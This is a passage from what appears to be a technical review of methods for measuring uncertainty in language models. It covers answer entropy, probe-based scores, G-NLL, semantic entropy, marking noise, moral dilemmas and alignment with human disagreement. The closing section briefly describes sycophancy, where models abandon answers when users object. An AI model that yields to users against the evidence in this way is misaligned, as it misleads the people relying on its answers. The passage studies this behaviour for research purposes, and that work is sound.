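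$$\text{EAS} = H_1^{\text{probe}} + H_2^{\text{probe}} + \dots + H_{T-1}^{\text{probe}},$$

where $H_t^{\text{probe}}$ is the entropy of the forced answer after token $t$, and $T$ is the position of the last token of the final answer.

For comparison, they computed answer entropy from 64 responses to each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then repeated the comparison with a second model and with AIME, an American mathematics competition. These are the Pearson correlations between EAS and answer entropy:

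| Model | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.54 | 0.68 |

A correlation of 0.60 means EAS accounts for about 36% of the variation in answer entropy between questions. Zhu and colleagues describe the correlation between answer entropy and the perplexity of the whole response as weak. Their explanation is that low perplexity indicates fluent text, which a model can produce while its answer is still uncertain. Response length and the mean probe entropy also tracked answer entropy less closely than EAS did.

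One reasoning trace can probably indicate how other traces would vary, because a model tends to consider the same candidate answers each time. Scalena and colleagues compared the confident intermediate guesses in separate gpt-oss-20b traces for the same mathematics problem. The number of guesses found in both traces, divided by the number found in either, was typically 0.71.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of the four options along the trace. On questions with low answer entropy, one option became the most probable early and stayed that way, while on those with high entropy, the most probable option changed repeatedly. At intermediate entropy, another option often overtook the early leader late in the trace. They argue that the mean doesn't capture these late reversals because the model is confident at most individual positions, while the sum also reflects how long the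 uncertainty lasted.

But the sum also grows with length. The probe entropy averaged about 0.66 bits, so a 3,000-token trace would have an EAS of around 2,000 bits, far above the 2-bit maximum for four options. EAS can rank questions by uncertainty but does not estimate the entropy itself. It probably also overstates uncertainty on long calculations with only one outcome. One chemistry question in the experiment led to responses of more than 6,300 tokens, partly because of long formulas, and the model answered it correctly every time.

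Length may also explain part of the score's practical benefit. Zhu and colleagues trained both models on the 5,000 examples with the highest EAS from a large set of mathematics problems. Accuracy on AIME was 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points higher than after training on random examples. Training on the longest examples instead raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.7 points.

A more serious limitation is that when an answer has several tokens, the probe includes all but the last token of the correct answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Qwen models split numbers into single digits. If the correct answer is 204, the probe supplies "20" and measures only the uncertainty about the final digit. A model that always answers 137 has zero answer entropy but may be quite unsure what follows "20". The correlation of 0.82 therefore partly reflects how well the model's reasoning fits the correct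 answer. Because the probe requires part of the correct answer, nobody can compute the score in this form for a question whose answer is unknown. The GPQA results avoid this problem because each answer is one letter.

Each probe follows a different partial text, although Zhu and colleagues describe the method as a single forward pass. A 3,000-token trace therefore needs about 3,000 short probes. If the program reuses its earlier computations, this is still much less work than generating 64 full responses.

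### Token entropy over the whole response

A simpler option is to average the ordinary token entropies over the trace and the answer, without any forced answers. The difficulty is that many uncertain tokens in a trace have little to do with the answer. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate connectives and formatting, such as "Wait", "So" and line breaks, from all other tokens, which they call content. If the first group has a total probability of $s$ at some position, the token entropy there is

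$$H = h(s) + s\,H_{\text{connective}} + (1 - s)\,H_{\text{content}},$$

where $h(s)$ is the entropy of the choice between the two groups. Suppose a model at the start of a sentence is equally likely to use one of four connectives or to go straight to a number it has already settled on. The entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0, or 2 bits. In the middle of a calculation, an even choice between "12" and "7" has an entropy of only 1 bit, although it matters far more to the answer.

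In Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics and in a distilled reasoning model, connectives and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the fifth of token positions with the highest uncertainty. Ignoring these tokens would not be safe, since the reasoning may go in a different direction after "Wait" than after "So". In the distilled model, the choice of connective carried up to 0.81 nats (1.17 bits) of information about the next content token at the positions measured. Papamichalis and Ruane therefore add a term for this influence to their upper bound on answer entropy. The bound sums entropies over the whole trace, so for a long trace it will usually be far above the few bits of entropy that the answers can have.

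Full-response entropy can nevertheless be more informative than entropy at the answer. *Don't Blink* compared the two in three reasoning models on questions about images, using only responses that ended normally. The table gives the gap in mean token entropy between wrong and right answers, in standard deviations. A positive number means that wrong answers had higher entropy. In each cell, the first number is for the full response and the second for the answer span:

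| Questions | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images (HallusionBench) | 1.46 / 0.54 | 1.01 / −0.03 | 0.90 / −0.83 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 0.64 / 0.08 | 0.61 / 0.11 | 1.04 / −0.15 |
| Expert-level exams (MMMU-Pro) | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.79 / −0.25 |

Full-response entropy was higher for wrong answers in all nine cases, while answer-span entropy was clearly higher for them in only three. For GLM on the altered images, mean answer-span entropy was lower for wrong answers (0.055 bits) than for right ones (0.096 bits), so the model was more certain of its answer tokens when it was wrong. When *Don't Blink* fitted a simple error predictor on one dataset and tested it on another, full-response entropy did better than answer-span entropy in 16 of 18 cases.

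These results show that the reasoning trace contains signs of difficulty that the answer tokens lack. The experiment did not measure answer entropy, so the results do not show that full-response entropy measures it. A hard question may make a model more uncertain about its wording and method even if it reaches the same answer every time.

### Asking again after the trace

Another approach is to keep the finished trace and ask for the answer a second time. In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) remove the original answer, add "The final answer is" to the trace and let the model generate up to 16 tokens by greedy decoding. They tested this with six reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The second answer matched the first for 87.6% of correct traces and 24.7% of incorrect ones.

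The second figure is surprisingly low if a finished trace almost determines its answer, and it varies between tests. In one run of Qwen3-8B on technical problems from the Minerva set, 31% of answers were correct and 67% of second answers matched the first. Even if every correct trace produced a match, at least 53% of the incorrect ones must have produced one too. Unfinished traces may explain some of the mismatches on other tests. Qwen3.5-9B solved only 58% of the problems in MATH500, compared with 77% for the older and smaller Qwen3-4B, and a length limit that cut off many of its responses could explain the gap.

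Matching alone had a mean AUROC of 0.751 for separating correct from incorrect responses. The full TrAC score adds the token probabilities of the second answer and a profile of log-probabilities and token entropies along the trace. A logistic regression, trained on responses marked as correct or incorrect, combines them. Yu and colleagues compared it with voting, which uses the share of the most common answer among eight full responses:

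| Method | Mean AUROC | Time relative to one response |
|---|---|---|
| TrAC, one trace | 0.894 | 1.02 |
| Vote among eight responses | 0.878 | 2.39 |
| TrAC combined with the vote | 0.916 | 2.41 |

Voting uses no labelled examples, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But a version of voting trained on the same labels reached only 0.871, which suggests the labels alone do not explain the advantage. The lead over voting was small and came mostly from easier problems. Voting was slightly ahead on MATH500 and Minerva.

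The second answer is most useful when all eight responses agree, because the vote share cannot rank those cases. This happened in 7,485 cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 243 of them. The second answer and its token probabilities ranked these cases with an AUROC of 0.839.

Outside mathematics, the order was reversed. On science questions and a date-reasoning task, voting had a mean AUROC of 0.791, compared with 0.685 for the second answer with its token probabilities. The split of answer entropy suggests that this is because asking again keeps the trace fixed, and so measures only the uncertainty that remains given that trace. A new run is needed to detect whether another trace would lead just as firmly to a different answer.

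## Which measure better predicts a wrong answer?

Neither measure predicts wrong answers better across all models and tasks. On short factual questions, the sequence NLL of one greedy response can do as well as semantic entropy estimated from ten samples, but published comparisons differ on which is better. Answer entropy has one value per question, so it can't separate a model's right responses to a question from its wrong ones, whereas token-level scores can, though often only slightly better than chance.

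### Why uncertainty should predict errors at all

A calibrated model is right as often as its probabilities imply, so it will often be wrong when its answers are spread across many categories or when even its most probable answer has a low probability.

Both measures can miss wrong answers when a model isn't calibrated. A model that has learned a false fact, like the one that kept expanding AFC as Asian Football Confederation, can repeat it in every sample and give each of its tokens a high probability. The answer entropy and the NLL are then both near zero.

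Consistent answers also limit how well entropy can rank errors. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions, and its entropy is zero for 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Its entropy is then zero on 90% of questions, about the same share as for Gemma 3 27B in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. Entropy cannot rank the zero-entropy questions against each other, so its AUROC is at most 0.63, even if it ranks all the others perfectly. Token probabilities can still differ among those zero-entropy questions, and TrAC used them to find some of the errors that eight samples agreed on.

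### The case for NLL

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, make a theoretical case for using a single NLL. They start from scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a probability distribution once the outcome is known. The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at the outcome's surprisal. The zero-one rule sets it at 0 if the outcome was the most probable one and at 1 otherwise. If the outcomes are the model's own responses and $y^*$ is the most probable response, the expected penalties are

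$$\text{logarithmic: } H(Y), \qquad \text{zero-one: } 1 - p(y^* \mid x).$$

The first measure is the entropy over whole responses. The second ranks questions in the same order as $-\log p(y^* \mid x)$, the NLL of the most probable response.

The full derivation has another term in each case, for how far the model may be from the true distribution. Aichberger and colleagues leave it out, as most of the field does, because estimating it would require comparing many models that fit the training data. This term could reveal a confident error if those other models disagreed with the model being measured.

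A good reason to prefer the zero-one rule for predicting errors is that entropy can be higher on a question the model is less likely to get wrong. Suppose a calibrated model splits evenly between two answers to one question. On another, it gives one answer 60% and spreads the other 40% evenly over 20 alternatives. The answer entropy is 1 bit for the first question and 2.70 bits for the second, but the model's most likely answer is wrong 50% of the time on the first and only 40% of the time on the second.

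However, that argument concerns the probability of the most common answer, not the most common wording. In Kuhn and colleagues' example of "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1), the most probable response has an NLL of 1 bit, the same as if the model had split evenly between "Paris" and "London", even though the two wordings of Paris have a combined probability of 0.9. Aichberger and colleagues note that the zero-one rule can also be applied to answer categories, where it gives one minus the probability of the most common answer. Estimating that takes several responses, and they leave it to later work. The theory therefore supports using the top probability instead of entropy, but not using token-level measures instead of answer-level ones.

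Finding the most probable response would require searching every possible text, so Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy response and call its NLL G-NLL. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response. If the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, the greedy response has probability 0.30, but a response that starts with "B" (probability 0.4) and continues with probability 0.9 has probability 0.36. In simulations with 20 possible tokens and responses of four tokens, where the exact values can be computed, greedy decoding came close to the exact value in most cases. Entropy estimates varied considerably even with several samples.

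### G-NLL against semantic entropy

Aichberger and colleagues tested six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of elementary mathematics problems. The models answered either in a short phrase or in a full sentence. Each entropy estimate used ten sampled responses, while G-NLL used only the greedy response, which was also the one marked right or wrong.

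G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 settings. Its mean was 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, which counts responses, and 0.690 for semantic entropy with summed probabilities. The means over the six models show how the lead depends on the task and the marking:

| Answers and marking | G-NLL | Discrete semantic entropy | Semantic entropy, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
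| Short phrases, language-model judge | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Full sentences, language-model judge | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

G-NLL's lead over discrete semantic entropy is small, about 0.01 when a language model judges the answers. Hoche and colleagues' trained equivalence encoder raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by about 0.12, so a better way of grouping answers by meaning could reverse the result. G-NLL lost in five settings, all involving either Falcon Mamba writing full sentences or the instruction-tuned Llama 70B, the largest and most capable model tested. On the Llama model's full-sentence answers, G-NLL scored 0.562 and discrete semantic entropy scored 0.600.

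G-NLL also has a built-in advantage because it scores the response being graded, while semantic entropy measures the spread of answers regardless of which one the model gave. A closer comparison would replace semantic entropy with the share of sampled responses that agree with the greedy one.

Even so, G-NLL nearly matched or beat measures that need ten times as many responses, which is a strong practical argument for it. On TriviaQA, the NLL of the greedy response predicted errors clearly better than the NLL of a randomly sampled one. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step and so finds more probable responses, improved the result only slightly.

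### Other comparisons disagree

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. On TriviaQA and on biomedical questions, semantic entropy was the best single method on all four of the paper's performance metrics, well ahead of sequence NLL.

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), the better predictor depends on the dataset. For Llama-3.2-1B, the mean NLL averaged over several responses had an AUROC of 0.686 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.601 for semantic entropy. On CoQA's passage-based questions, semantic entropy did better, with 0.637 compared with 0.549 for NLL. The two were nearly equal on TriviaQA (0.670 for NLL and 0.672 for semantic entropy), and both performed at chance level on Natural Questions.

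Small test sets account for some of the disagreement. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared semantic entropy with token margin, which measures how far the top token leads the second, on 200 TriviaQA questions. Token margin scored higher for Llama-3.2-3B (0.718 to 0.691) and slightly lower for Qwen2.5-3B (0.887 to 0.892). But Llama answered only 12 of the questions correctly and Qwen only five. For Llama, the 95% interval for semantic entropy ran from 0.50 to 0.86, so the test could not have detected differences of this size.

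*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, a later and broader comparison from the laboratory behind G-NLL, concludes that no single method suits every task. With verdicts averaged across several language-model judges, length-normalised semantic entropy was among the three best methods in 56% of question-answering tests and G-NLL in 38%. G-NLL did well on code generation, where responses are longer.

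### Hard questions and wrong responses

An AUROC usually pools responses to many questions, so it can be high even if a score can't separate right from wrong responses to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. On the easy question, nine responses are right and all ten have a score of 1. On the hard question, one response is right and all ten have a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5.

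Answer entropy always behaves like the score in this example, because every response to a question has the same entropy. It can indicate that a question is hard but can't help to choose among the responses. (The share of votes for each answer can, if the most common answer is the right one.)

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* tested how well token-level scores distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, and how well they distinguish questions a model answers more accurately from those it answers less accurately. It collected 512 responses to each question from five reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and two Gemma 4 models. The questions came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions and from GPQA-Diamond. It used the AUROC for the first test. For the second, it took pairs of questions that a model answers with different accuracy and measured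 how often mean certainty was higher on the question with higher accuracy. Both measures equal 0.5 at chance.

| Certainty score, averaged over the response | Between questions | Within a question |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the logits of the 1st and 20th tokens | 0.740 | 0.615 |
| Mean surprisal of the 20 most probable tokens | 0.733 | 0.615 |
| Token entropy (reversed) | 0.664 | 0.532 |
| Log-probability of the most probable token | 0.659 | 0.528 |

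The last score is the closest to mean NLL, and it was barely better than chance at distinguishing right from wrong responses to the same question. In all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, discrimination was better between questions than within them. Pooling hides this weakness because about 99% of the pairs of right and wrong responses come from different questions. The logit gap had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 for pairs from the same question.

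Part of the gap between the two columns comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which only the first column includes. Without them, the logit gap's figure in the first column falls from 0.740 to 0.666, and the remaining difference from 0.615 in the second column could be due to chance. For token entropy and the top token's log-probability, the first column is still clearly higher.

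### What the average token score includes

Some of the variation in these scores is unrelated to correctness. The geometric mean probability of the top token was about 0.98 for tokens containing digits and 0.77 for ordinary words, so a response with more arithmetic looks more certain than one with more explanation. The model was also more certain of the later tokens in a multi-token word, since the first token leaves few ways to finish the word.

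Giving words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight, regardless of how many of each a response contains, improved the ranking of questions for all five models (from 0.767 to 0.807 for Qwen3-8B) and the ranking of responses within a question for four of them. Dropping the later pieces of words did not help consistently.

A token's position in the response also matters. The first 1,000 tokens contain most of the information about how hard the question is, but almost none about whether the response is right. That information is concentrated near the end. For four of the five models, the tokens of the final answer best ranked responses to the same question, although the mean AUROC was only 0.633.

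*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* turns these findings into a sampling method. For each question, the program keeps generating responses until 32 of them have a high enough logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has generated 256. Hard questions therefore get more responses. It then ranks the responses by the logit gap over their last 500 tokens and gives higher-ranked ones more weight in a vote. These are the mean results over the five models:

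| Number of responses | Votes | Accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 256 | Equal | 78.71% | 100% |
| Always 256 | Weighted by late certainty | 79.71% | 100% |
| Set by early certainty | Equal | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Set by early certainty | Weighted by late certainty | 79.54% | 17.6% |

The saving comes from early certainty, and late certainty adds about one percentage point of accuracy. The saving looks large partly because the baseline of 256 responses is high. The winner of a vote often stays the same after the first few dozen responses, so drawing fewer for every question would also save a lot.

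The small gain from weighting is unsurprising given such a weak signal. Even a perfect ranking may not change the result of a vote. If four responses agree on a wrong answer and one is right, doubling the weight of the right one still leaves the wrong answer ahead by four to two.

### Why REWIND found a stronger signal

*REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer difference between right and wrong responses to the same problem. They sampled 20 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH500. On 463 problems, the model gave both right and wrong answers. On 88% of these, mean token entropy was higher for the wrong responses than for the right ones, and the median increase was 84%. Across all responses to the 500 problems, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.746.

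The last figure is compatible with the pooled AUROC of 0.707 for token entropy in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. Both figures mix differences between questions with differences between responses.

The 88% figure compares right and wrong responses to the same question, but it uses their averages, which are less noisy than single responses. Suppose a question has ten right and ten wrong responses, and the entropies in each group follow a normal distribution with equal spread. If a single wrong response has higher entropy than a single right one 65% of the time, the wrong group has the higher average 89% of the time. So 88% of questions can correspond to a within-question AUROC of only about 0.65. The AUROC would have to be higher if most questions had an uneven split of right and wrong responses.

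Averaging cannot explain the whole difference. The same calculation gives only about 60% when applied to the 0.53 for token entropy in the table above. The choice of language model probably accounts for much of the rest. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, token entropy had a within-question AUROC of 0.67 for the smaller Gemma model and 0.50 for both Qwen3 models, so results differ as much between models in that experiment as they do between the two papers.

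Which measure predicts better may also depend on the kind of error. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 48% of MATH500 at temperature 1 and 67% at temperature 0.25, so many of its errors at the higher temperature come from sampling unlikely tokens. After such a token, the model must continue unfamiliar text, which would tend to raise its token entropy. Token entropy may not rise in this way when a reasoning model follows a plausible but mistaken argument for thousands of tokens.

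Ding and colleagues also found, consistent with this explanation, that wrong responses had the highest token entropy on questions the model usually got right, and lower entropy on questions it usually got wrong. Token entropy therefore seems to detect occasional errors better than consistent ones. REWIND uses this by regenerating a response from just before its entropy peaks. Adding this step to a method that regenerates from random points raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.6% to 77.6%.

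### Subject and model

Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, tested entropy on about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The models answered directly with the number of an option, so the entropy at the answer token should be close to the answer entropy. The table gives its AUROC for predicting errors:

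| Subject | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Physics | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| All subjects | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

How well entropy predicts errors in a subject depends on the model. For Phi-4, entropy predicts errors in biology (0.73) but hardly at all in mathematics (0.55). Sychev and colleagues emphasise this difference and attribute it to the amount of reasoning required. But for Qwen 72B, entropy predicts errors in mathematics as well as it does for Phi-4 in biology.

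The amount of reasoning a question needs explains only part of the pattern. Sychev and colleagues had another model estimate how many reasoning steps each question needed. For both Phi-4 and Qwen 72B, the AUROC was only 0.06 lower on questions that needed many steps than on those that needed few, while the gap between the two models was about 0.2. Phi-4's worst subject was law, which seems unlikely to require long calculations. A threshold or ranking that works for one model and subject may therefore be useless for another.

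### Can a model learn to detect its own confident errors?

If consistent errors left some other trace inside the network, training might teach a model to recognise them. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would assign to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

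The correlation between the confidence that the models stated in words and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. Yax and colleagues then compared the trained models' predictions with output consistency, which is one minus the ratio of answer entropy to its maximum. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

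In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, so the models could learn which kinds of problem they get wrong. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy in science or medicine, their predictions again tracked consistency.

Training on correct answers led the models to something close to answer entropy when the questions were unfamiliar. This is evidence that answer entropy is the more general signal, and that confident errors and confident correct answers may look the same inside the network. The models were small and answered without reasoning, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

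### How the marking can favour one measure

All these comparisons depend on which responses count as correct, and automatic marking makes mistakes. If the mistakes are random, they do little harm to the ranking. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* shows that flipping each label with probability $p$ gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1 - 2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p,$$

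a formula that is exact if right and wrong answers are equally common. With 10% of labels flipped, AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same.

Santilli and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes biased if marking mistakes correlate with the uncertainty score. Their main example is response length. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model responds "The capital of France is Paris". The response contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches. Its ROUGE-L score, which combines these two proportions, is 0.29, so the usual threshold of 0.5 marks it as wrong. Long responses also tend to have a high sequence NLL, so the NLL appears to have predicted an error even though the answer was correct.

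Santilli and colleagues checked ROUGE-L against human verdicts on 450 responses and found that its agreement with people also depended heavily on the threshold, which is another reason to prefer language-model judges. G-NLL's results are consistent with a small bias of this kind. For short answers, its lead over discrete semantic entropy was about 0.02 with word-overlap marking and 0.01 with a judge.

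A researcher could make NLL look better by choosing a favourable marking method. When *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* searched for the marking method most favourable to each measure, G-NLL's share of top-three places rose from 38% to 69%, while that of length-normalised semantic entropy rose only from 56% to 67%. Using judges only partly solves this problem, because with a single judge the standard deviation of an AUROC could reach 0.04, which is larger than many of the differences between measures. Averaging four judges roughly halved it.

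*A Tale of Two Error Categories* reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in language models and found that 61 used automatic marking, but only 14 of those compared it with human judgement. It then ranked seven uncertainty measures using human marking of four small models' responses to questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA.

By these human verdicts, no measure was best overall. A response's probability, with or without length normalisation, came first in three of 12 combinations of model and question set. The share of samples that did not contradict the response also came first in three, while semantic entropy never came first. The entropy over whole responses, which includes uncertainty about wording, came last in nine. Each combination had only about 100 questions, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

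Automatic marking lowered AUROC most for the measures that did best under human marking. The formula above explains part of this, since an AUROC far from 0.5 has further to fall. But some rankings also reversed, which random marking mistakes would not cause on average. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the share of samples that did not contradict the response had an AUROC of 0.82 with human marking, and length-normalised probability had 0.72. With automatic markers of middling quality, the first averaged 0.64 and the second 0.80. A researcher who used these markers on the same responses and scores would have chosen the token-level measure, although the answer-level one was better at finding real errors.

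An automatic marker's overall accuracy did not reliably predict how much it would distort the ranking of uncertainty measures. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* therefore recommends having people mark a sample of responses and checking whether the measures rank in the same order under human and automatic marking. In its experiments, about 100 responses per model and dataset were enough to tell good markers from bad ones.

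## What does answer entropy show when no single answer is correct?

If a question has no correct answer, such as whether to tell a white lie, answer entropy can't predict errors. A model that answers "yes" and "no" equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, whether it has no settled preference, is reacting to the wording of the question, or varies its answers much as people do. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare answers across wordings, compare the model's entropy with disagreement among people, or test whether the model changes its answer when someone objects.

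### Moral dilemmas

Scherrer and colleagues surveyed 28 models, all now old, on 1,367 moral scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 of these, most annotators agreed that one action, such as stopping for a pedestrian, was clearly better. The other 680 paired two objectionable actions, such as helping a terminally ill mother to die or refusing her request. Scherrer and colleagues used a rule-based program to match each response to one of the two actions, then split the entropy of the pooled answers into a part within each version of the question and a part between versions.

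Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were divided in the ambiguous ones. Separating uncertainty within each version of a question from inconsistency between versions explains some of the exceptions. Three small OpenAI models were fairly certain within each version, but had high pooled entropy even in clear scenarios because their choice changed with the order of the options or the question template. For example, a model that always picks the first option listed has zero entropy within each version and 1 bit after pooling. The smallest Google and BigScience models were uncertain within versions, which is closer to real indecision or to not understanding the question.

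Seven models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, had a mean pooled entropy of about 0.7 bits in the ambiguous scenarios. Scherrer and colleagues interpret this as a typical split of about 80/20, but an even split on 70% of scenarios and complete certainty on the rest would give the same mean. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave these models definite moral leanings. In support of this, the choices of GPT-4, the two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had pairwise correlations of at least 0.75, and all four mostly refused to assist in the mother's suicide. The survey included only models, so it can't show whether they are overconfident compared with how people would divide on the same dilemma.

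Low entropy doesn't guarantee that an answer matches common sense either. At least seven of the 28 models strongly favored the option of cheating at cards by dealing themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck.

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon and colleagues used scenarios from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They gave 32 open-weight models 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions, such as younger or older people and more or fewer lives. They began each response with "Case" and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. These two tokens had about 98% of the probability, so the entropy over them is close to the full answer entropy.

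Confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident on every dimension, and most Llama models were not. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are much less decided on whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both. The entropy of one model's answers to a dilemma may therefore depend more on the model than on how hard the dilemma is.

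Kwon and colleagues then applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, while the models were answering. Total entropy rose, mainly because mutual information between scenario and choice increased, while the average entropy within a scenario hardly changed. The models were therefore about as certain of each individual choice as before, although Kwon and colleagues describe the result as reducing overconfidence. Their choices did vary more from one scenario to the next, but some of that variation may be noise. Dropout switches off different parts of the network each time, so if each scenario ran only once, the calculation would count these random differences as differences between scenarios.

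With 10% dropout, the preferences of 24 models moved closer to people's and those of seven moved further away. Noise could explain part of this improvement too, because it weakens extreme preferences, which would bring a model closer to people if its preferences were more extreme than theirs. Noise can't easily explain the change in Qwen3-8B, which tended to save fewer lives without dropout and more lives with it.

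A forced choice also can't show whether a model would decline to decide if it were allowed to. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) let six models pass Moral Machine dilemmas to a human, and they did so in 68% to 100% of cases. The paper interprets these rates as recognition that the dilemmas have no objectively correct answer, but they could equally reflect general caution about life-and-death decisions. When a model passes nearly every dilemma to a human, the passing rate doesn't show which ones it finds hardest.

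### Does entropy follow human disagreement?

A model's entropy could help identify controversial questions if it rose on the questions that divide people. In *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) compared eight uncertainty measures with the entropy of people's answers to 38 Pew Research Center opinion questions. Entropy over the ten most probable tokens matched human disagreement best overall, but less well in larger models. They counted a correlation of 0.3 as meaningful, but with 38 questions its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.57, so it could be due to chance.

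In a follow-up, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) tested ten Llama and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,998 survey questions. They report that choice entropy, top-k entropy and entropy over the whole vocabulary each had a correlation of at least 0.5 with human disagreement in every model. But the models seldom agreed with people on the answers. Their top choice matched the most popular human answer on 27% to 43% of questions, where chance would give about 26.5%, and their rankings of the options matched the human rankings at close to chance level.

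So the models seemed to track how much people disagree without sharing their opinions. A simpler explanation is that the questions had different numbers of options, and more options allow higher entropy for both people and models. Suppose half the questions have two options and half have five, and that the human and model entropies vary independently between 50% and 100% of the maximum for that number of options. Their correlation would be 0.79, even though, for a given number of options, the model's entropy would not predict how divided people are. Comparing only questions with the same number of options would remove this effect.

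The number of options can't have inflated the results of Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, because they used the same 28 labels for every text. Three to five people had labelled the emotions in each of 2,000 Reddit comments. Inoshita and colleagues collected 40 responses per comment from each of four language models without training them for the task, and compared the entropy of the models' labels with that of the human labels. They also tested RoBERTa, a much smaller model that had already been trained on this dataset:

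| Model | Rank correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.219 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.235 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the dataset | 0.471 |

The correlations for the four language models are weak even though the sample favoured strong correlations. Annotators agreed completely on a quarter of the comments and disagreed completely on another quarter, compared with 14% and 6% in the full dataset. However, the human entropies are noisy. If three annotators choose one label each, the entropy can only be 0, 0.92 or 1.58 bits, so even a perfect measure of how divisive a comment is would correlate with them at well below 1. RoBERTa reached a correlation of 0.47, but it had probably seen many of the 2,000 comments in training.

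The models' entropy also combines uncertainty about which labels apply with the number of labels selected. At temperature 0, ten responses to the same comment should be nearly identical, yet GPT-5.4-mini's entropy still had a correlation of 0.216. The likely reason is that the prompt let models select several labels at once. A response that lists both amusement and annoyance contributes 1 bit of entropy, although the model may be certain that the comment expresses both.

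Inoshita and colleagues stress that repeated sampling doesn't simulate a group of people. Annotators disagree because they differ in background and in how they read the context, while repeated samples all come from one model. The correlation between human and model label rates was highest for emotions with obvious verbal markers. It was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, which often comes with the word "thank", and 0.10 to 0.15 for approval, which depends more on the speaker's intention.

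### Separating uncertainty from sycophancy

We can also study what answer entropy means by testing whether it predicts a model's later behaviour. Models often abandon an answer when a user objects, and researchers usually attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Guo and colleagues argue in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* that a model may also change its answer because it was unsure to begin with. Their method, MUSE, measures answer entropy before the user objects and then records how often the model switches.

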